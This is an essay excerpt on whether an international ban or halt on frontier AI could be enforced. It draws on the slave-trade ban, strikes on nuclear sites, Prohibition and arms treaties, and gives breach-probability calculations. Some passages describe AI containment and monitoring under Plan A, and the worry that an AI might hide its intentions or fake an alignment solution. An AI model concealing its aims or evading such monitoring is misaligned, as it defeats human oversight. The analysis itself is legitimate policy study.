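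Sabotage may slow an AI project without stopping it. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached, according to the MIRI essay. AI developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they can return to the last good copy after an attack. In the war games the essay describes, the two sides sabotaged each other constantly and both kept advancing, though more slowly. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues argue that neither country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

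A simple calculation shows how much depends on repair. Suppose that each attack costs a project D months of work and that the attacker can manage one every I months, where I is greater than D. In each interval the project makes I − D months of progress, so work that would have taken T months takes

T × I / (I − D)

If each attack delays a project by three months and attacks come once a year, a two-year project takes two years and eight months. Sabotage stops the project completely only when the delay from each attack is at least as long as the time between attacks. A developer who can restore a saved copy in a week would lose little time, but one whose chips are destroyed and who cannot buy more because of export controls might need years to recover. Strikes would therefore be far more effective combined with control of the chip supply than on their own.

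The RAND group also doubts that the threat of attack would change a government's mind. A government that defies the threat may lose only its project, which it would lose anyway by giving in, so it has little reason to comply. The weakness resembles that of a law that took a slave trader's ship but imposed no fine. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a defiant government would also have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would take money from research, and that visible defences would confirm its intentions to everyone else.

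Defences could also make the situation more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, states could threaten them only with missiles. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy allowed a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack. China's leaders might choose to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war.

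Mazarr would instead have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI industries, try to stay roughly level, and scatter, hide and protect their data centres so that neither was tempted to break the promise. This might well make war less likely, but it would also make a halt much harder to enforce, because inspectors would struggle most to find hidden and scattered data centres.

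The MIRI essay instead recommends drawing the line earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them. Other countries could see such a violation in time to respond. The earlier line would also bring MAIM close to the treaty MIRI has drafted, and would sacrifice many of the benefits of AI that Hendrycks and his co-authors hoped to keep.

### What bombing nuclear sites achieved

Attacks on nuclear programmes are the closest modern precedent. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France had built for Iraq near Baghdad. The Security Council, including the United States, condemned the attack unanimously. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources for *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), found that the programme had been drifting before the attack and that Saddam Hussein afterwards put far more effort into a secret one. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections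 that followed ended the secret programme. For years people cited Osirak as a clear success because Iraq never got a bomb.

Syria fits the optimistic view better. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria had built in secret with North Korean help. Israel said nothing publicly for more than ten years and Syria denied that the building had been a reactor, so the Syrian government could avoid retaliating without looking weak. Syria apparently never tried to rebuild, though a civil war began there in 2011. A large AI power would not depend on a single facility and on foreign help to build it, as Syria did.

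Iran had several nuclear sites, some of them deep underground, and its own trained scientists. Israel attacked in June 2025, and American bombers joined nine days later. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear program at a few months, while the Pentagon later put it at up to two years. Iran suspended its cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. In February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again, on a much larger scale and with wider aims.

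*If Anyone Builds It* cites the American strike of 2025 as a precedent for this kind of enforcement. It is a precedent, and the strike did damage the buildings. But the attackers lost much of their ability to monitor the nuclear programme and were at war again within nine months. A trained model is also harder to track than uranium, because a developer can copy it to another country before an attack.

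In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps examined when states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of countries without nuclear weapons between 1941 and 2000. States were more likely to do so if they had already fought the other country, if it was highly autocratic, and if the two had very different foreign policy interests. Their second study, *Attacking the Atom* (2011), examined whether the attacks worked. It covered wartime raids, such as those on heavy water production in German-occupied Norway, and Israel's peacetime strikes. Some attacks caused useful delays, but others had little direct effect.

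Their first study suggests that governments respond to who is building a weapon as much as to the weapon itself. If governments treated AI the same way, they would threaten an old enemy more readily than a friend. That would be a serious flaw in a ban based on the belief that superintelligence is equally dangerous whoever builds it.

In some ways AI would be an easier target. A frontier data centre is hard to put underground because it gives off so much heat. In March 2026 Amazon said that drones had directly hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and that another strike had damaged its equipment in Bahrain. Cloud services failed, and the company advised customers to move their work to other regions. These were wartime attacks that had nothing to do with stopping superintelligence, but they show that a fairly cheap weapon can put a data centre out of action. They also show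 that a developer with computers elsewhere can carry on.

### Holdouts that can hit back

Britain was much more careful with countries that could do it serious harm than with Brazil, Portugal or Lagos, none of which could strike London. It never passed a law like the Aberdeen Act against the United States or France, although slavers sailed under both flags. In 1858, when British cruisers boarded suspected American slavers near Cuba, the United States protested and sent warships. Britain gave up its claim to visit American ships in peacetime and waited for a treaty, which came in 1862.

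Nuclear weapons make this difference far greater. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before it could test a bomb. President Johnson decided against an attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Even a weak country without nuclear weapons can sometimes deter an attack. In 1994 the United States considered bombing a North Korean reactor, but North Korean artillery could have killed huge numbers of people in Seoul.

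A leader deciding whether to strike a nuclear-armed holdout would have to compare two catastrophes. Let a be the amount by which the strike lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe, and e the chance that it starts a nuclear war. If the AI catastrophe would be k times as bad as the war, the strike reduces the expected harm only when

e < a × k

If human extinction would be four times as bad as a nuclear war, a leader could accept up to a 20 per cent risk of war for a strike that lowered the chance of extinction from 10 to 5 per cent. If the strike lowered the chance from 1 to 0.5 per cent, the limit would be 2 per cent. Someone who thinks that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, and that a strike would prevent it, should accept nearly any risk of war. Yudkowsky reached his position in 2023 by roughly this reasoning. A strike that only delayed the project would reduce the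 chance of extinction by less, so the case for it would be weaker.

Few governments hold beliefs as strong as his, so a threat to bomb a nuclear power over a training run would be hard to believe. This matters less if both the United States and China join the ban. Russia, India, Pakistan and the other nuclear-armed states do not make frontier AI chips in quantity, so a coalition that controlled the supply could hold them back for some time without military force. If either the United States or China stayed out, the other could impose sanctions and withhold technology, but it would have no military option that a sensible leader would want to use.

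## How much evasion a ban can survive, and for how long

Even a coalition that can hold back every other government will miss some violators. A great many slave traders evaded the ban on the slave trade. Historians know roughly how many because slaving voyages left traces in port books, court files and newspapers. SlaveVoyages, an online database, uses records of about 36,000 voyages to estimate the size of the whole trade.

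### How long the slave trade leaked

The database's estimates of the captives who left Africa, rounded and sorted by destination, are:

| Years | All captives | Bound for Brazil | Bound elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1801–1825 | 1,880,000 | 1,130,000 | 750,000 |
| 1826–1850 | 1,770,000 | 1,240,000 | 530,000 |
| 1851–1866 | 226,000 | 9,000 | 217,000 |

That is about 750,000 captives a decade in the first period, 710,000 in the second and 140,000 in the third. These totals are higher than the ones Kaufmann and Pape used. If they are right, about 3 million captives left Africa after 1811, rather than 2.3 million, and the navy freed about 5 per cent of them.

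From the 1820s, "elsewhere" mostly meant Cuba. Spain's ban took effect in 1820, but slavers kept landing captives on the island until about 1867, bringing in more than half a million people over some 47 years. Slavers also brought around three-quarters of a million people to Brazil after its ban of 1831.

In 1849, forty-two years after the Act, many MPs called the British campaign a failure, with good reason. The slave trade collapsed after Brazil's law of 1850. If ships had kept carrying people at the average rate of the previous 25 years, they would have carried about 900,000 more by 1866 than they did. That comparison is crude, since planters might have wanted fewer enslaved workers anyway, but even half of that figure would be about 450,000 people.

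A ban can be evaded this widely and still do a lot of good when the harm comes one voyage at a time. Each time a trader decided that another trip wasn't worth the risk, several hundred people escaped a crossing that killed about one captive in seven, and nothing other traders did later could undo that.

### When one breach could be enough

Some violations of an AI ban would be like single slaving voyages, in that no one of them would defeat the ban. A student who trained a model at twice the legal limit would break the law but endanger almost nobody, and a government could tolerate thousands of such cases. But supporters of a halt worry that one project could build a superintelligence that nobody can control. If they are right about the danger, a ban would fail even if it stopped 99 out of 100 such projects.

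Let p be the chance, in any one year, of a decisive breach, meaning a project that reaches superintelligence before anyone stops it. If p stays the same and each year is independent of the last, the chance of getting through n years without one is

(1 − p)^n

| Yearly chance of a decisive breach | None in 10 years | None in 20 years | None in 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 55% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 5% |
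| 10% | 35% | 12% | 0.2% |

These are illustrations, because there is no data for estimating p, but they show how demanding the standard is. A halt would need to keep p at about half a per cent to have a 90 per cent chance of lasting twenty years.

In practice p, the yearly chance of a breach, would fall as hidden chips wore out and rise as methods improved. If p started at 1 per cent and doubled every five years, the chance of twenty years without a breach would be about 35 per cent, nearly the same as if p stayed at 5 per cent.

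Uncertainty about p makes the outlook slightly better than the average value of p would suggest. If p is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 10 per cent, the average is 5.5 per cent, which would give a 32 per cent chance of lasting twenty years. The correct figure is 47 per cent, the average of the table's 82 and 12. After ten years without a breach, the probability that p is 1 per cent would rise from 50 per cent to about 72 per cent. Trust in a halt could therefore grow to some extent over time, although an ongoing secret project looks much the same from outside as no project.

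This all assumes that one breach would be a catastrophe. If superintelligence instead arrived gradually, or stayed under its makers' control, a breach would put other countries at a serious disadvantage, but they might recover. An AI ban could then withstand more evasion.

### What a delay is worth

Supporters of a halt often reply that even a temporary one can be worth having. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, says in Axios' *First look* that delay "gives society more time to prepare". The breach calculation gives this reply some support. If we count only the full years before a decisive breach, a halt meant to last 20 years lasts on average about 18 years when p is 1 per cent and 12 when p is 5 per cent. When p is 10 per cent, the halt has only a 12 per cent chance of running its full course, but it still lasts about 8 years on average.

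People get to live those years whatever happens next. But the years reduce the eventual danger only if somebody uses them to make AI safer, and a halt that breaks down could leave the world worse off. Say that the risk of catastrophe when superintelligence arrives is 10 per cent without a halt. Safety research during a completed halt cuts it to 5 per cent, but if the halt fails, a secret or hurried project raises it to 15 per cent. With s as the chance that the halt lasts, it lowers the overall risk when

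s × 5 + (1 − s) × 15 < 10

This requires s to be above 50 per cent. Over twenty years, a halt with a 1 per cent yearly chance of a breach passes the test and one with a 5 per cent chance fails it. For someone who puts the risk without a halt at 90 per cent, a halt that ends badly can add little to the danger, so they should almost always accept the delay. People who agree on how likely a ban is to fail can therefore still disagree about whether to try one, because they differ on the risk without it.

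### Ten years for what?

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It describes in detail what the extra time would be for. Its six authors, who include Kokotajlo, call the proposal Plan A and describe it as a recommendation, not a prediction. *Agreements Have a Clock* examined the pause in this plan, during which the stock of chips keeps growing.

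The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains the plan in *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips and find an estimated 98.5 per cent of existing ones. They move these into data centres that each side's auditors can inspect with monitoring equipment, which would take a year or two to get ready. In the early 2030s companies start training stronger models again, under a ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise together. The companies have to publish their research, though not the models' parameters.

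Under the plan, development stops in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. The plan does not assume that developers can trust these systems, so it keeps them in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and has people and other AI systems monitor them. Very large numbers of these systems then work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably want what its developers intend. The plan's guess is that this work could be finished by about 2040.

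Most of this would slow development rather than halt it, and the project has a separate name, Plan S, for a complete stop. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* expresses sympathy for Plan S but argues that even a good version "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so". It says a full stop is better if the agreement can last and stronger models would add more danger than help with safety research. Scher and colleagues, who would postpone superintelligence for "potentially decades" if necessary, are closer to favouring a full stop.

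Plan A relies on AI systems that may be untrustworthy to solve the problem of making AI trustworthy, and on people being able to tell a real solution from a convincing fake. Stopping development entirely would avoid those risks, but human researchers would then have to do most of the work with today's models, and nobody knows how long they would need.

Alexander gives several reasons why the delay can't last much longer than a decade or two. He worries most that agreements between rivals tend to break down. His second reason is that inspectors might miss 1.5 per cent of chips. The AI Futures Project calculates that a country using those chips for a secret programme would need somewhat more than ten years to reach a decisive advantage. In the comments on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan adds that such a programme would have about a thirtieth of the computing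 power that the leading laboratories had before the deal. The ten-year estimate allows for competent planning by the cheat, but it depends on inspectors finding the other 98.5 per cent of chips. Epoch AI publishes estimates of how many AI chips companies have sold and who owns them, but no government has yet tried to locate them all.

Alexander's third reason is that training keeps getting cheaper. He also thinks a long delay would leave the world exposed to other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, that advanced AI might help prevent. Those dangers could eventually outweigh the remaining risk from AI, and he puts that point decades away.

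### Surveillance that has to grow

Matthew Barnett argues in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that if dangerous AI gets cheaper to build every year, enforcers of a ban have to watch more people every year. (He is not the Barnett who co-wrote *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*.) Based on an estimate of how much computation the human brain does, he reasons that developers should eventually be able to train human-level AI with about 10^24 FLOP. That much computation cost around $1 million when he wrote in 2023. It is also the main limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

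The price of computing has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. Barnett calculates that if a ban made hardware eleven times as expensive, ordinary progress could cancel the increase within about a decade. Algorithms are even harder to control, since small teams can improve them and publish the results online. Barnett compares the incentive to break a ban with the incentive to become a tax haven. Governments have tried for years to close tax havens and failed, and the only country to develop advanced AI would gain far more than a tax haven does.

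Barnett concludes that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably need a worldwide police state, though he says he is uncertain. He illustrates this with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "freedom tag", an imaginary device with cameras and microphones that everyone must wear round the neck. Nora Belrose fears that a global government strong enough to enforce a ban would greatly raise the risk of permanent tyranny, which she regards as an existential catastrophe in itself. Barnett accepts that a police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but he doesn't think the evidence for such a catastrophe is anywhere near strong enough.

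The argument is much stronger for a fifty-year ban than for a ten-year one. In the first decade, inspectors would mostly watch chip factories and large data centres, which is intrusive for companies but not for ordinary people. The problem arises when a dangerous project can run on hardware that ordinary people own, which even Scher and colleagues would not monitor.

AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* disputes this picture. It asks the reader to imagine telling someone in 1978 that no nuclear power plant started in the United States from then on would be finished before 2023. The listener might have assumed the cause would be a war, an economic collapse or a police state. Instead, regulators kept tightening the rules until new plants were no longer profitable, and the rest of society carried on.

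It also offers reasons why the same might happen with AI. Most new work in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and when regulation destroys such a cluster, it seldom reappears abroad, because it needs investors, trained people and a reliable legal system. Preventing an invention is also much easier than preventing other countries from copying one that exists. Algorithms improve quickly today because so much money and talent goes into them, so a long pause should slow their improvement as people move to other fields.

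The point about talent is a good answer to Barnett's cost trends, which he projects as if the industry would keep investing. The nuclear example is less convincing. American regulators had to stop only American companies, and their policy could succeed even if France and China built reactors. An AI ban has to stop the most determined government as well as the average company. AI Impacts itself mentions that the Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons and then kept developing them.

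AI Impacts and Barnett disagree less about timing than their conclusions suggest. According to AI Impacts, most of the historical pauses it relies on lasted about fifty years, and Barnett has argued that ordinary regulation might sustain a fifty-year pause in AI research. They disagree mainly about much longer pauses. To sustain those, AI Impacts thinks persuasion matters more than policing, since any institution has to convince each new generation that it is worth keeping.

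The ban on the slave trade eventually needed less policing because the market for captives in the Americas disappeared once Spain ended slavery in Cuba in 1886 and Brazil ended it in 1888. The temptation to build advanced AI, by contrast, would probably grow during a ban as the cost fell. Unless researchers made the technology safe or people stopped wanting it, inspections would have to continue indefinitely.

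### A pause that nobody lifts

Barnett also worries that a ban could last too long. In 2023 he estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. Governments might choose this openly or repeatedly extend a short pause. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended part of its nuclear industry for three months, and the suspension became part of a permanent exit from nuclear power.

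He thinks an AI pause would be extended by default if developers had to prove their systems were safe. He doubts anyone could prove this within decades, because an AI might hide its intentions even from a close examination. By then, workers afraid for their jobs and people who liked things as they were would have joined the ban's supporters.

This seems to conflict with the prediction that a ban would collapse, but both could come true, because a ban can remain law after it has stopped working, as Brazil's did between 1831 and 1850. For AI that could be the worst outcome, because the ban would put honest developers out of business while secret ones carried on.

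Finke suggests that governments could avoid an all-or-nothing decision on lifting the ban by raising the compute limit in steps as they met agreed conditions. They could stop at any point. A council of experts could decide when to take each step. Asking it to predict the overall chance of catastrophe would invite disputes, because a government may weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the experts. The council could instead have the narrower task of judging whether researchers had solved a published list of problems, like the prize problems that mathematicians set. The list would be easier to apply than a general promise of safety, though somebody would still have to know in advance which problems mattered.

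People who think superintelligence would kill everyone would gladly accept a permanent ban, but others fear a future without AI. AI Impacts quotes Sam Altman as saying that the choice is to make AI go well or "wait for the asteroid to hit", and Alexander as putting the chance of death or severe decline within a century, without AI, at more than 50 per cent. AI Impacts thinks both are far too gloomy and that people would go on making progress in medicine, energy and much else. Whoever is right, voters waiting for cures that AI might have found would constantly press for an end to the ban.

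### The jump at the end

When a pause ends, developers may be able to do at once what they would otherwise have done over several years, because they would have more chips and better ideas about how to use them. Researchers call this stored-up capacity an overhang.

Tom Davidson works through this problem in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. Plan A holds back software but lets companies keep building data centres. Total computing power rises about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, about five times faster. The speed-up is therefore

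5^(number of tenfold increases)

Two tenfold increases would make the explosion 25 times faster, and four would make it about 600 times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year without the plan would take about two weeks if the plan broke down in 2033, and less than a day if it broke down in 2040. A government that broke the agreement could also start using all the forbidden algorithms. Knowing this, each side might be tempted to break the agreement first.

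Plan A tries to prevent this by making the new hardware unusable once the deal ends. China would build its data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, where the other country's forces could easily reach them. The chips would also stop working unless the rival country kept authorising them to run. If one country cheated, the other would destroy the cheater's machines.

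Davidson doubts that governments would go through with destroying a cheating rival's data centres, because they would expect to lose their own in return, and their economies would depend on them by then. The fear of retaliation that deters a nuclear attack would also deter the honest side from punishing the cheat. He leans towards stopping the growth of hardware first and letting software advance slowly, partly because governments could easily switch to building data centres later but would hate to tear down ones they had already built.

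A halt that also ended AI chip production would avoid most of this problem, but better methods for using the existing chips could still accumulate. If methods improved by only 1.5 times a year, the same chips could do about 58 times as much after ten years. This kind of halt also has a weakness that Plan A lacks. Because the legal laboratories would be frozen, a hidden project would not have to be very large to overtake everyone, and the countries that discovered it might have nothing comparable to defend themselves with.

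### Two clocks

Abolitionists took twenty years to get from their first committee to an Act of Parliament, and the Atlantic slave trade continued for another sixty. Some forecasters now expect AI to take over AI research within about a year.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's latest forecast for a superhuman AI researcher, defined as the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without AI. Every forecaster thinks this will probably happen in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

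Their forecasts have changed quickly. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo brought forward his median date for a fully automated programmer from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a 50 per cent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The latest change came mainly from an estimate by METR, which measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times.

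The group's simpler methods give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Its full model, adjusted to fit METR's estimate, gives February 2027. But that model had put the chance of so much acceleration by November at under 4 per cent, and the forecasters say they don't yet know why it was wrong. They also want an industry-wide pause, though that is no reason to dismiss their numbers.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes very different reactions from other people. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, and many others remain sceptical of forecasts of short timelines altogether.

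The campaign for an AI pause is less than four years old, counting from the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023. At the same stage, the British abolitionists lost their first big vote in the Commons. If an AI law took as long as theirs, it would pass in 2043, three years after Plan A's date for superintelligence.

The twenty years are a little misleading, though. The Commons voted for gradual abolition after five years, and the Lords and the war caused much of the remaining delay. Five years after the open letter would be March 2028, which is too late if the November forecast is right but leaves ample time if superintelligence arrives in the 2030s. A halt on AI would also need fewer governments than ending the slave trade did, since two countries host nearly all the leading companies.

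A halt that started late would be harder to maintain as well as harder to adopt. A secret project that began in 2026 would depend mostly on human researchers, but one that began after companies had built superhuman AI researchers could try to steal those AIs. In the AI Futures Project's default scenario, superintelligence arrives only two months after AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. A hidden project with fewer chips would take longer. But if it took two months, and other countries had a 10 per cent chance of discovering it each month, they would have a 19 per cent chance of finding it in time.

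## What other bans show

The slave trade is a single case, so any pattern in it may be an accident. In *Global prohibition regimes* (1990), the political scientist Ethan Nadelmann compared it with piracy, drug trafficking, counterfeiting, aircraft hijacking and other activities that governments have jointly tried to suppress, to try to explain why such bans spread around the world and why only some of them work.

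### Which activities governments can suppress

He gives two main reasons why bans spread. Governments need each other's help against crimes that cross borders, because the police of one or two countries can't reach everyone involved. People also object to some activities for reasons that have little to do with money or power, including religion, compassion, fear and prejudice. Britain had both motives in its campaign against the slave trade.

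*Nadelman* (2008), a reader's notes on Nadelman's article, quotes his account of how a ban develops. At first most societies accept the activity, and governments often take part in it. Campaigners then persuade people that it is evil and press every state to make it a crime. If they succeed, police in much of the world act against it under international conventions. Only some bans go on to reduce the activity to a small scale in remote places, as the ban on the Atlantic slave trade did in the 1860s. The movement to halt frontier AI is still at the campaigning stage. Treaties have been drafted, but the most important governments are promoting the industry.

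In Nadelmann's view, whether a ban gets that far depends mostly on how easy the activity is to police. Governments do badly against activities that need only common materials and no special skill, that are easy to hide, that nobody reports, and that meet a strong demand with no good substitute. Pirates needed ships, crews and ports where they could sell their loot, and their victims complained. Slave traders needed ships and access to long stretches of coast. Drug dealers can carry a week's stock in a coat pocket, and their customers don't report them to the police.

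Near-universal membership does not make up for this. By 2005, 180 states had joined the 1961 convention on narcotic drugs, and drugs were still easy to buy in most of them. *Change is Possible*, a history of international drug control by Paoli, Greenfield and Reuter, finds that the system has concentrated almost entirely on supply. Nadelmann later campaigned against prohibition, as *An Anti-Prohibition Article* (1993) shows, so he is not a neutral judge of drug policy. But few people on either side claim that enforcement has come close to ending the trade.

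A ban can fail to end a trade and still reduce it. Caulkins (2025), in *Legalization, Decriminalization, and Other Alternatives to Prohibitions That Create Illegal Markets*, looks at bans on many different goods and services and finds that they often shrink a market, though at a price. Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, explain what determines the price. Enforcement pushes up prices, as the naval patrols did. If buyers cut their purchases by a smaller percentage than the price rises, they end up spending more in total on a smaller quantity. With a constant elasticity e (the percentage fall in purchases for each 1 per cent rise in price), cutting sales to a fraction x of their old level multiplies total spending by

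x^(1 − 1/e)

If enforcement cuts sales by a fifth, buyers' total spending rises by 25 per cent when the price elasticity of demand, e, is 0.5, and falls by about 11 per cent when e is 2. Illegal sellers spend much of this money on hiding, bribery and replacing what they lose, so enforcing a ban more strictly wastes more money when people badly want what is banned.

Some demand for AI is probably sensitive to price, and some is not. A company that wants a slightly better customer-service model might give up if unregistered chips became five times as expensive, because it could use an existing model. A government that expects its future security to depend on AI would pay the higher price.

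By Nadelmann's criteria, frontier AI now looks more like the slave trade than like drugs, because it needs rare skills, large buildings and chips from a narrow supply chain. He also notes that technology can change how easy an activity is to police. If better algorithms let people build dangerous models on ordinary computers, a ban on frontier AI would start to face the same problem as drug bans.

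### Two banned products

Americans had a similar problem with alcohol. From January 1920, the Eighteenth Amendment banned making, transporting or selling it, but not drinking it. Most big brewers and distillers closed or switched to other products, but smugglers brought liquor from Canada and the Caribbean, doctors prescribed whiskey, and anyone with fruit, sugar and yeast could make wine at home.

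Harp (2010), in *Globalization of the U.S. Black Market*, says that Prohibition made alcohol stronger and worse, and increased drunkenness, accidental deaths, corruption and violence. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated in 1991 that alcohol consumption first fell to about 30 per cent of its pre-Prohibition level, then recovered to between 60 and 70 per cent. This lower consumption is hard to reconcile with a general rise in drunkenness, but people may have drunk less alcohol overall while what they drank became more dangerous. Smugglers preferred spirits to beer because a bottle of spirits holds more alcohol in less space. An AI ban enforced by counting chips would likewise favour the methods that need the fewest chips.

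The states repealed Prohibition in December 1933, partly because governments in the Depression wanted the jobs and tax revenue that legal alcohol would bring. Harp points out that the war on drugs failed in the same ways but kept popular support. One likely reason is that most adults in 1933 could remember drinking legally, while few voters have ever bought heroin legally. If a government banned the use of AI, people who use it every day would remember having it, as the drinkers did, but a halt to training would take away only models they have never tried.

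The ban on ozone-depleting chemicals was much more successful. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam, damage the layer of the atmosphere that blocks ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production, and in the 1990s they agreed to phase it out almost completely. Every member of the United Nations has joined the treaty, and they have eliminated about 99 per cent of the chemicals it covers.

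Only a few large companies made CFCs. DuPont, which produced around a quarter of the world's supply, earned only about 2 per cent of its revenue from them and could sell the replacements. Under the Montreal Protocol, richer countries paid poorer ones to convert their factories, and members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that hadn't joined.

Some producers and smugglers still cheated. Smugglers brought CFCs into the United States in the 1990s, and from about 2012 foam manufacturers in eastern China used the banned CFC-11 because it was cheaper. Scientists measuring the air reported in 2018 that CFC-11 emissions were rising. In 2019 a second team traced around half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell again. Air measurements had revealed a violation that no inspector had reported, but only about six years after it began. A secret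 AI training run would release no gas that a foreign laboratory could measure, and it could finish in much less time.

### Experiments that scientists gave up

In July 1974 eleven scientists led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, asked their colleagues to stop two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They feared that someone might create a bacterium that spread cancer or resisted antibiotics. They had no legal power to enforce this moratorium, but nobody is known to have broken it. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with safety rules that let most of the work resume.

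The scientists asked for very little, and the pause lasted only about seven months. Only a few laboratories could do these experiments, and they depended on public funds. A researcher who broke the pause could not have published the results without admitting it. None of this restrained the Soviet government, which was setting up a secret weapons programme at about the same time to exploit the new genetics.

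The taboo on human reproductive cloning has lasted longer. Since Dolly the sheep was announced in 1997, nobody has shown that they cloned a human. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, counts cloning and the genetic modification of people among the valuable technologies that researchers barely pursue. She stresses that many countries hold back without a formal agreement, although she thinks the technology would make them more competitive. The United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration against human cloning in 2005. A 2020 survey of national policies by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of 96 countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo, and none expressly allowed it.

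The Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke the norm against creating babies from edited embryos. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. His punishment probably strengthened the norm, but the authorities acted only after he had announced the births.

Governments gave up less here than Grace's description suggests. Cloning often fails in animals, infertile couples can use other treatments, and parents can already screen embryos for many inherited diseases. A government that cloned its best scientists would wait about 25 years to learn whether the clones would become scientists too. The restraint may not last if the techniques become safe. In late 2025 an American company called Preventive said it had raised $30 million to research whether embryo editing could be done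 safely.

### Weapons that states gave up or kept

In 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned such weapons completely. Most members appear to have complied. The United States and Britain had nuclear weapons, and their planners doubted that germs would be much use on a battlefield. They also saw that if germ weapons spread, poor countries would gain a cheap way to threaten rich ones.

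The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, and then expanded its own biological weapons programme to tens of thousands of workers. Many worked for Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug company. Soviet officials did not believe that the Americans had stopped their programme, and the treaty provided no inspectors to check. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western intelligence agencies were suspicious but had no proof until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the violations in 1992.

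A very large secret project can go on for more than fifteen years before an insider exposes it. A country might not be able to hide a frontier data centre for as long, because satellites can see one, whereas a fermenter looks much like other drug-making equipment. The Soviet motive is more worrying for an AI treaty, because a government that assumes its rival is cheating may cheat too, even if the rival is honest.

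Attempts to control nuclear weapons began before the bomb existed, when the physicist Leó Szilárd tried to persuade his colleagues to keep their discoveries about nuclear fission secret. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. One of them, a 2015 study by Grace, found that Szilárd's success was limited or ambiguous at best. Soviet spies later infiltrated the Manhattan Project, and the philosopher Toby Ord concludes that even wartime secrecy would leave rivals close behind a leading AI project.

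In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body control of uranium and all dangerous nuclear work. The historian Waqar Zaidi and the AI governance scholar Allan Dafoe describe the years from 1944 to 1951 as a rare period when leaders seriously considered international control. The plan failed because of the growing Cold War, secrecy, domestic politics and worries about sovereignty. Boudreaux and colleagues, in a study that Hatz also reviews, say the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949.

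The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 required much less. It let the five countries that had already tested a bomb keep their weapons for the time being, while the other members promised not to build any. Boudreaux and colleagues think this became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other, which gave both a reason to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but today nine do. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving and tested a bomb three years later. Iraq and Libya joined and cheated, but neither got a weapon.

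Most countries that explored building a nuclear bomb gave up. South Africa dismantled six finished weapons before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. The United States protected countries such as West Germany and Japan, and pressed South Korea and Taiwan to drop their programmes. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria. The treaty helped by letting countries that gave up the bomb still use nuclear power under inspection.

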